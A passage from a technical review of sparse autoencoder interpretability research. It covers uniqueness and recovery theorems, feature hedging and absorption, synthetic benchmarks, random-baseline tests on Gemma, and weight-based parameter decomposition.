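The proof starts with the inputs that contain a particular set of K features. The other dictionary reconstructs each of these inputs with one of finitely many groups of at most *k* latents. If no group covered the whole K-dimensional space that the features span, the inputs would lie on finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces, which the richness condition rules out. One group must therefore cover the whole space, so *k* is at least K. If *k* equals K, that group spans the same space as the features. Two sets of features that share one member then correspond to two groups that share one latent, and that latent must point in the shared feature's direction.

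To rule out a dictionary with fewer latents than features when *k* is below 2K, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents that reconstruct its direction. They show that any set of features is linked to at least as many latents as there are features in the set. By Hall's marriage theorem, each feature can then be matched to a different latent, so the dictionary must have at least as many latents as features.

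The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that are no smaller and only slightly less sparse. Suppose there are four perpendicular features, two of them active on each input, and a dictionary whose first two directions are tilted slightly away from each other within their plane. The tilted pair can still reconstruct both features exactly with positive activations, but each feature now needs both latents, so some inputs use three latents instead of two. A researcher who sets *k* to 3 instead of 2 therefore has no guarantee of finding the original directions.

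An oversized dictionary is less of a problem if *k* is right. If an exact dictionary has more than M latents, with at most K active at a time, then by the same argument about shared latents it must contain every atomic direction and leave its other latents unused.

### The blue-square example

The example of three colours and three shapes has six features, two of them active on each input. Richness requires every pair of features to appear together in infinitely many ratios, but blue and red never appear together, and blue and square appear together only at equal strength. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the six separate features, and it doesn't rule out the dictionary of nine combinations.

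The theorem does apply if we start from the nine combinations. Each input contains exactly one combination, so K is 1, and richness requires only that each combination occurs. No two combined directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5, so the lower restricted isometry property holds with γ = 0.71. The nine combinations then count as atomic, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least two latents on some input, as the six-latent dictionary does. Under the theorem, the units for these data are combinations such as "blue square", although six features generated the data.

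The answer changes if colours and shapes vary in strength independently. A single latent for "blue square" can't reproduce every ratio of blue to square, so the dictionary of nine combinations, with one latent active at a time, is no longer exact. Full richness still fails because two colours never appear together, but the argument about shared latents works under a weaker condition. Blue squares now fill one plane of activation space and blue circles fill another, and the two planes share only the blue direction. Any exact dictionary that has the property and activates at most two latents at a time must therefore contain a latent for blue. The same reasoning applies to the other five features.

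Anders and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a toy model learned pairs of features even when the features' strengths varied independently. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their network placed the two features in each set in opposite directions. Equal amounts of the two cancel, which violates the lower restricted isometry property the theorem requires.

### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

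A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has features, and its reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, and let T(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features except the *m* most common. A dictionary of *m* latents recovers feature *i*, in both direction and firing pattern, if

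pᵢ ≥ C·T(*m*)

where C doesn't depend on *m* or M. A growing dictionary should therefore add rarer features while keeping the common ones.

The theorem assumes that the learned dictionary has the lower restricted isometry property, that its sparsity limit is the true K, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other, and feature strengths must vary over their whole range.

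Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with a person who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. One word for the pair would save space, but to describe a tree elsewhere, the person would need that word and another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take no more space than those two words and describe each object alone more briefly.

The proof has to rule out latents covering a common feature only piecemeal, which could happen if different inputs with the same K features used many different groups of latents. The lower restricted isometry property prevents this because it forces nearby inputs to have similar codes. One group must therefore serve a whole region of inputs and span nearly the same space as the features. As before, the proof then isolates single features from the latents that groups share. The tail T(*m*) enters because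 a dictionary of the *m* most common features would have an error of at most K·T(*m*). A learned dictionary with an error close to that can't reconstruct a much more common feature badly, because doing so would add too much error.

If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/*i*², the tail beyond *m* sums to about 1/*m* on the same scale. The condition becomes 1/*i*² ≥ C/*m*, so the guarantee covers the √(*m*/C) most common features. With C = 1, that would be 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072, which is less than six times as many features for a dictionary 32 times as large. Michaud and colleagues' tentative estimates for Gemma Scope imply that frequency falls more slowly, with an exponent of 1.5 to 1.7. The number of guaranteed features would then grow only as *m* to the power 0.33 to 0.41.

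The proof's constants make C greater than 10¹⁹ even for inputs with only two active features. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*², a dictionary that doesn't already cover every feature would need more than 10¹⁹ latents for the guarantee to apply to even the most common one. The theorem therefore describes what happens in the limit. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover a much larger share of the features than it guarantees.

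### Parents and children

The recovery principle does not cover hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog", where the child feature never appears without its parent. A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which the parent is always active with exactly one child. If such a family is common enough, the learned dictionary has a latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child.

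The theorem doesn't promise the right directions, because the data don't determine them. If the parent has direction a and strength *u*, and a child has direction c and strength *w*, then for any λ of zero or more

*u*·a + *w*·c = (*u* + λ*w*)·a + *w*·(c − λ·a)

Both sides are equally sparse, and both latents fire on the same inputs as before, but the child's direction has changed. So in a hierarchy, the theory uniquely determines when units fire but only partly determines their directions.

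Feature absorption corresponds to a negative λ, where the parent latent fires less when the child is present. Peng and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, in which case absorption would require the parent latent to have a negative activation. In the derivation of absorption for "short", the "short" and "starts with S" features always have strength 1, so this assumption fails and the theorem doesn't rule out absorption.

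### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts. They used Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They increased the number of active latents, *k*, from 32 to 128 as the SAEs got larger.

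They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 4,096 latents, about 70% were persistent. The share was lower at the smallest size and at 32,768:

| Latents | Larger SAEs to match | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, *k* = 128 | Nemotron, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
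| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

The last two columns show persistence when the smaller SAE had 128 active latents, as the largest SAEs do. It fell in five of the six cases.

These figures are compatible with the stitching experiments of Leask and colleagues, who found that 43% of the latents in their second-smallest dictionary had no close match in the smallest. The recovery principle predicts that many of a larger dictionary's latents will be missing from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead looked for a smaller dictionary's latents in larger ones.

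The random seed partly explains why directions fail to persist. Two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents and different seeds shared only 54% of their directions, not much more than the 48% that persisted in both larger SAEs. At 4,096 latents, SAEs with different seeds shared 87%, so changing the size matters more there.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient for this purpose. "Blue" and "blue square" have a similarity of 0.71, so a latent for blue could count as persistent even if the larger SAE had replaced it with combinations. Comparing when latents fire is a better safeguard, because the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5 if the three colours and three shapes are equally common. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents still persisted at size 4,096.

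One experiment tested whether the data matter by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, of principal components. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections share some datasets, and principal components are an easy baseline to beat because small changes in the data can alter most of them.

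The last prediction is that a large enough SAE recovers both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species by looking for the single latent that best detected each category. At every level, average detection was best in the two largest SAEs. For places, they had to embed questions such as which continent a city is in, because no SAE reliably detected the continent without the question.

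Some parent latents disappear at medium sizes and return at larger ones. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent fires on 88% to 100% of words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent fires on all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the others, most of which now activate latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, a general latent again fires on at least 93% of each group, and each group also has its own latent.

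The return is weak evidence about dictionary size, because the largest SAEs also have a limit on active latents that is four times as high. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. If so, we can infer little about the model's units from the loss of general latents, and adding latents without raising *k* may not bring them back.

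Peng and colleagues also propose that latents in small SAEs are often mixtures of atomic features, which they call "molecules". One latent in an SAE of size 4,096 responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they rebuild its direction from separate latents in their largest SAE. Leask and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their meta-SAE, and sparse reconstructions alone can't show which conclusion is right. Peng and colleagues treated the largest SAE's latents as the atoms without testing whether they divide further.

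The theory also doesn't predict how many latents should persist. A result near zero would have counted against it, but 40% would fit it as well as 70%. Persistence could also have other causes. For example, two features that always occur together would produce the same combined latent at every size. More frequent latents persist more often, as the theory predicts, but they also agree more across seeds, perhaps just because they get more training. Finally, an embedding model's single vector per text may be organised differently from the activations of a model that generates text. Peng and colleagues name testing on those activations as the natural next step.

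### What the encoder can't compute

Uniqueness theorems concern the best sparse code for each input, but an SAE's encoder computes its code in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as an approximation that is exact only if the encoder is flexible enough and well trained.

A standard encoder can fail to find the right codes, as the first section's three directions 120° apart show. Suppose the inputs are d₁, d₂, d₃, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. The latent for d₁ should have an activation of 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, and 0 on d₂ and d₃. To give the same positive output with and without d₂, its encoder row must be perpendicular to d₂, and by the same reasoning to d₃. In two dimensions, only a row of zeros is perpendicular to both, and a latent with that row has the same activation on every input. A search over all codes with at most two active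 latents would find the right code for each input.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in general that if there are more features than dimensions, and two or more features are active at once, no encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity can recover every sparse code, even where exact recovery is possible. The proof covers all possible sparse inputs, so the encoder's error could still be small on the inputs that a particular model produces. A stronger encoder may also find features that the network itself can't use, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose a weak one.

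Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason why SAEs with identical decoder directions can activate different latents for the same input. If four of the directions lie in one plane, two of them can reconstruct any point in the plane as well as the other two can.

They prove that codes and dictionaries nearly match across runs under a weaker form of the isometry condition, which applies only to combinations of latents that the data activate. Reconstruction error must also be low, and the latents must occur in varied combinations and strengths. While checking the proof with the software Lean, they found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak and replaced it.

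Nelson and colleagues then changed a TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty on redundant directions, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions across runs and the overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

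| Design | Directions, synthetic data | Overlap, synthetic data | Directions, Pythia 160M | Overlap, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two runs share about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input. TopK scores are low on synthetic data partly because the known features there can have negative strengths and ordinary latents can't.

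On synthetic data, the encoder was clearly the obstacle. For dictionaries trained without the five-step encoder, applying a separate sparse solver raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91. Runs with the five-step encoder agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of a fixed list of directions, in which case a more flexible encoder would have more ways to fit them equally well.

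### What the L1 loss prefers

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the assumption that sparse features generated the data and studies which dictionaries minimise the L1 loss with a perfect encoder. Any optimum must satisfy a condition on each pair of latents. Let θ be the angle between the directions of latents 1 and 2, and let z₂ be the activation of latent 2, which is zero on some inputs. Then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values that

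z₂ / (average of z₂) − 1

takes on inputs where latent 1 is off.

If latent 1 represents "dog" and latent 2 represents "labrador", then latent 2 is off whenever latent 1 is. The expression is always −1 on those inputs, so cos θ must be 1, which means the two latents have the same direction. An L1-optimal dictionary therefore can't contain distinct latents for a parent and a child that never occurs without it. Splitting and absorption both avoid this conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive.

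Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. He found no violations on text like the SAE's training data, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The loss predicts that an SAE's latents will not include strict parents and children, so their absence is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks them.

Peng and colleagues' theorem limits only the number of active latents, so a parent such as "dog" can coexist with a child such as "labrador". Below that limit, turning off the parent has no sparsity benefit, whereas an L1 penalty falls with every reduction in activation. Whether both can be units therefore depends on how the researcher defines sparsity.

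The two theories also differ about very large dictionaries. As in the example of coloured shapes, an L1 penalty favours one latent along the sum of two directions over two separate latents. With unlimited latents, the L1 loss therefore has an optimum in which each input has its own latent, with two exceptions. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset share a latent, and inputs close enough to the offset need none. So Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary returns the true features is false for this loss.

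Peng and colleagues' theorems avoid that outcome because the lower restricted isometry property rules out many nearly parallel directions. The conjecture had no such rule to stop a dictionary from growing past the true features. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the property. Nelson and colleagues added a penalty to encourage it, which made the directions less redundant on Pythia, but runs with the SAE's usual encoder agreed slightly less on directions and clearly less on which latents were active.

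## Tests against known features and random baselines

Even when a dictionary is provably unique, researchers need experiments to check whether training finds it. With synthetic data, they choose the feature directions, so they can measure how many an SAE recovers. The test favours SAEs because the data fit their assumptions exactly, so there is little reason to think a design that fails it can find the features of a language model.

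### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, assigned 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features occurred independently, and each input contained 20 on average. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size (3,200 latents) and target L0 (20).

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK's success suggests that the data contain enough information to find the feature directions, so the other designs probably failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it fixes the limit on active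 latents for every input.

With this many latents, even a random dictionary could explain most of the variance. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with the closest of 3,200 other random directions. A greedy search that repeatedly picks the closest latent and subtracts its contribution would therefore remove about 12% of the remaining squared length at each step. After 20 steps, it would have removed about 90% of the original squared length, even if no latent matched a true feature.

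In a second data set, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common, as expected from Peng and colleagues' recovery principle. A complete dictionary would need every feature, but the percentages are higher if we count occurrences instead of features. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all feature occurrences, and one that recovered the top 43% would cover about 99%.

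A correct dictionary also doesn't guarantee correct activations. Suppose all features have equal strength and the encoder uses the true directions as its rows. The 20 features present in an input then interfere with every other latent, typically by √(20/100), or 0.45, times a feature's strength. Because nearly 3,200 features are absent, many of their latents exceed those of the present features. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 largest encoder outputs would belong to features in the input.

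### Why synthetic tests disagree

The other two large synthetic tests differ from this one in several ways at once. In the table, interference is the square root of the number of features present divided by the number of dimensions, as in the calculation above.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 256 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 64 |
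| Features present per input | 20 | 34 | 4 to 8 |
| Interference | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 | 256 or 512 |
| Latents active per input | 20 | 15 to 45 | 75 to 123 |
| Relations between features | None | Correlation and hierarchy | Parent and child pairs |

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, interference is low enough for a linear readout to work well. They used labels to train a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The classifiers averaged 0.974 out of 1, while the latents of the best SAEs averaged about 0.88. A linear encoder could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, but SAE training doesn't produce that encoder.

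Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. This is right for their data, where the hypothesis holds by construction, but in a language model both could be problems. They also deliberately gave their SAEs only a quarter as many latents as there were features, because real dictionaries are probably too small as well.

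Plascencia's SAEs had enough latents but didn't learn a sparse code. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, below the 0.95 required by the test. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would have changed little, since on average at most 34 of the 256 features had a match that close. Neither doubling the training nor using small random batches helped in the setting with the best alignment among the 256-latent SAEs.

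A more likely explanation is that these SAEs activated more latents on an average input than the space has dimensions, so reconstruction error did little to favor the true directions during training. The number of features per dimension is a less likely cause, because Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs reliably recovered most of the features in synthetic data with about three features per dimension, compared with four here.

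The ranking of designs also changes between studies. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20. TopK did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true features and their closest latents, and Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, Matryoshka came first. They didn't include TopK, scored recovery by one-to-one matching, and added a training term to revive dead latents at each level of the Matryoshka dictionary. A poor score may therefore reflect how a team trained a design, and this could also be true of the three designs that recovered almost nothing in the first test.

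### When the dictionary is too small

A dictionary with too few latents would be most interpretable if it represented some features cleanly and ignored the rest. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that the reconstruction loss instead rewards mixing features, which they call feature hedging. Their simplest example has two features and one latent.

Suppose a parent feature appears in 25% of inputs and its child appears in a fifth of those. Their directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child whenever it appears, for an average squared error of 0.05. If the latent tilts towards the child by an angle θ and fires at the best strength for each input, the error is

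0.3 − 0.25·cos²θ − 0.05·sin²θ − 0.1·sin θ·cos θ

The error is lowest at a tilt of about 13°, where it is 0.038, or 24% less than without a tilt. At that tilt, the direction contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. Chanin and colleagues trained such an SAE and found a ratio of about a quarter.

A small tilt reduces total error because it lowers error in proportion to θ on inputs that contain both features, but raises it only in proportion to θ² on inputs that contain the parent alone. Tilting can also happen without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent acquires a negative component of the missing feature. If they are independent, the latent acquires no such component, but the SAE's offset includes the missing feature at its average strength.

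A stronger sparsity penalty prevented mixing only for positively correlated features that also occurred separately. A latent that mixes two such features also fires when only the second is present, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B for hedging, in which a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, and also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should change along the new latents' directions once the missing feature has its own latent. They measured this change and subtracted the change along random directions. The difference was largest in SAEs with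 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero at every size tested, up to 65,536 latents.

In one case, the new latent responded to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used for that purpose. This fits the theory, but the measure can't distinguish hedging from other causes. If several latents tile a circle, adding another would also shift the directions of its neighbours, even though none of them had mixed two separate features.

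Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are subject to both distortions, since their inner levels are small dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues propose giving those levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 made the two distortions nearly cancel. On Gemma, several measures were best when each level had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. Chanin and colleagues don't expect any single set of weights to suit every feature.

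### When too few latents can fire

A low L0 creates a similar shortage. Even if the dictionary has a latent for every feature, the SAE can't use all the latents it needs on each input. In a test with five features, two of them present on average, *Sparse but Wrong* started an SAE at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired a component of it.

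A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. Researchers often compare designs by their reconstruction error at equal L0, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

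Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct. Setting it too low affected every latent, and the damage was hard to undo. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

Mixed latents share components, so their directions are less perpendicular to one another. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore proposes choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in its toy models. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting known concepts when L0 was near 200. Many SAEs in use have an L0 below 100.

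On one Gemma layer, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, so the similarity is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single value that is right for every latent.

Much of the evidence against canonicity comes from SAEs with an L0 below 100, including the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues and of Gerasimov and colleagues. If those values are too low for GPT-2, some features may lack matches because L0 was set poorly. But a higher L0 might not make separate runs agree more, since Lim and colleagues' runs on Pythia-70M agreed least at their highest L0, 256. Pythia-70M has far fewer dimensions than Gemma 2 2B, so a value that suits Gemma may be much too high for Pythia.

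Interference between features is more likely than hedging or a wrong L0 to explain the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests with equally common features. Their SAEs had the right size and average L0, and the synthetic features were independent. But with 32 features per dimension, the features couldn't all be perpendicular, unlike those in the tests where *Sparse but Wrong* found exact recovery at the true L0.

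### Frozen baselines on real models

On real activations, researchers usually judge SAEs by how well the latents perform. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good performance depends on learned features by training SAEs in which some parts stay random. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
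- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described a latent and then used the description to decide which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing test measured how well a single latent could predict a property such as sentiment or language, using a latent chosen for that property. The editing test replaced latent values to change one fact while preserving others. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

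The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These figures combine the best results of different baselines. The averages over three BatchTopK runs with an L0 of 160 show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
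|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so real differences in the remaining comparisons may have gone undetected. Still, the gaps are small for SAEs that differ so much in what they could learn. An SAE can also score well on the probing test through size alone, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any common property by chance.

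The editing test's score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a later Gemma layer and on Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. All these scores are close to that of no edit, so they provide little evidence about whether learned directions matter.

### How random the baselines are

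The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because training can turn its directions partway toward true features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore give a latent a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while the typical similarity by chance is 0.02.

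Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But the calculation is for an exact match, and a partial match may be enough to score well. The encoder is also trained, so a latent can detect a feature accurately even if its decoder direction represents that feature poorly. The interpretability test depends only on when a latent fires. A high score for this baseline is therefore weak evidence that random latents look interpretable.

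The frozen encoder tests that claim better, because its random rows determine what each latent responds to. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so random projections can produce some latents that a language model can describe, but far fewer than the headline comparison suggests.

An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen baseline. After a tenth of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while many of its decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may reconstruct well mainly by slightly adjusting random directions and choosing good combinations of them.

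Comparing training runs could test this explanation. Suppose two latents start in perpendicular directions, each keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, and both tilt as far as they can towards the same feature. Their similarity to each other is then only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Soft-frozen SAEs with independent starting points should therefore share almost no latents. Paulo and Belrose found that even large trained dictionaries shared 30% of their latents under a strict test, so many latents must move much further during training than soft-freezing allows. Agreement between seeds could separate trained SAEs from this baseline more clearly than the benchmark scores do.

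Near-equal scores mean that interpretability, probing and editing tests can't establish that a dictionary contains the model's features. The scores also don't show that the features are absent, because a dictionary of true features could score the same. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Yet they also argue from similar scores on Gemma that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models. If the scores can't detect true features, they can't show that TopK missed them.

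Paulo and Belrose found some interpretable latents in only one training run. If partly random SAEs also produce interpretable latents, a good description of one of these latents is weaker evidence that the latent represents something the model uses.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Researchers can also randomise the model an SAE is meant to explain. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find features even in untrained transformers.

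A sparse autoencoder could find interpretable latents in an untrained transformer because the transformer still processes real text. It assigns each token a fixed random vector, so the same word produces related activations wherever it appears. A latent that fires on one word, or on words that often occur together, could then be easy to describe even though the transformer has learned nothing about them. Its interpretability would come from the text and the way the transformer encodes its input.

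Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents were stable across seeds in a GPT-2 model with random weights, which suggests that stability is more informative here than interpretability. A latent that is both interpretable and stable is therefore better evidence of learned structure than one that is only interpretable. To attribute a particular latent to what the model has learned, researchers would also have to check that an untrained copy has no equivalent latent and that changing the latent has the expected effect on the trained model's output.

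## Other candidate units and the case for choosing by task

Given this evidence, some researchers no longer expect to find a network's own parts among SAE latents but still look for them elsewhere. Others choose whichever dictionary works best for the task. A more sceptical view is that a network may have several correct decompositions, with no fact about which one is its own.

### Decomposing the weights

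A network's activations change with the input text, while the weights that determine its computations stay fixed after training. Researchers using parameter decomposition therefore look for the network's parts in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, partly because SAEs appeared not to find canonical units. This method treats all the weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components.

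The components should be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (the network needs as few as possible on any one input) and simple (each involves as little machinery as possible). For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one component should hold it, perhaps across several layers. Removing that component should not change the output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

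The method estimates each component's influence on the output from gradients, keeps the *k* most influential, and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. But it worked only for a narrow range of *k*, and every component took up as much memory as the whole network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles by splitting each weight matrix W into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

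W ≈ u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. Small extra networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output, while another penalty pushes every *g* towards 0. A subcomponent should therefore have a *g* of 0 only if removing some or all of it, along with any other unimportant subcomponents, doesn't change the output.

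This requirement counts against subcomponents for combinations such as "blue square". Suppose a weight matrix turns the perpendicular unit directions b (blue), s (square) and c (circle) into the outputs p, q and r. The subcomponents p·bᵀ, q·sᵀ and r·cᵀ do this, and only the first two matter on a blue square. A single subcomponent, (p + q)·(b + s)ᵀ/2, also gives the right output there. But the matching subcomponent for blue circles, (p + r)·(b + c)ᵀ/2, responds to blue squares at half strength, so it adds (p + r)/2 to the output when its random multiplier is 1. The separate circle subcomponent outputs zero on a blue square, so its multiplier doesn't matter.

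### From toy models to language models

The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied it to a small transformer that copies repeated patterns and recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 Small, removing at most two subcomponents made the model less likely to link Tiger Woods with golf and had little effect on unrelated examples. These tests were qualitative and covered only a few tasks.

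In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method uses random multipliers and also searches for the multipliers that damage the output most. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model used about 10,000 in total and about 205 at any one token. Many have a clear role, such as detecting the word "it" or helping to close an angle bracket. In the attention layer they studied most closely, the subcomponents usually span several attention heads, so a single head isn't the natural unit there.

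When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In SAEs, the number of features in use does not level off in this way as more are made available.

Parameter decomposition can now be applied to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained decompositions of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, alongside dictionaries for their activations. It used 24,576 components for GPT-2 Small and 36,864 for each of the other two models, with about 32 active on average.

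### Could these components be canonical?

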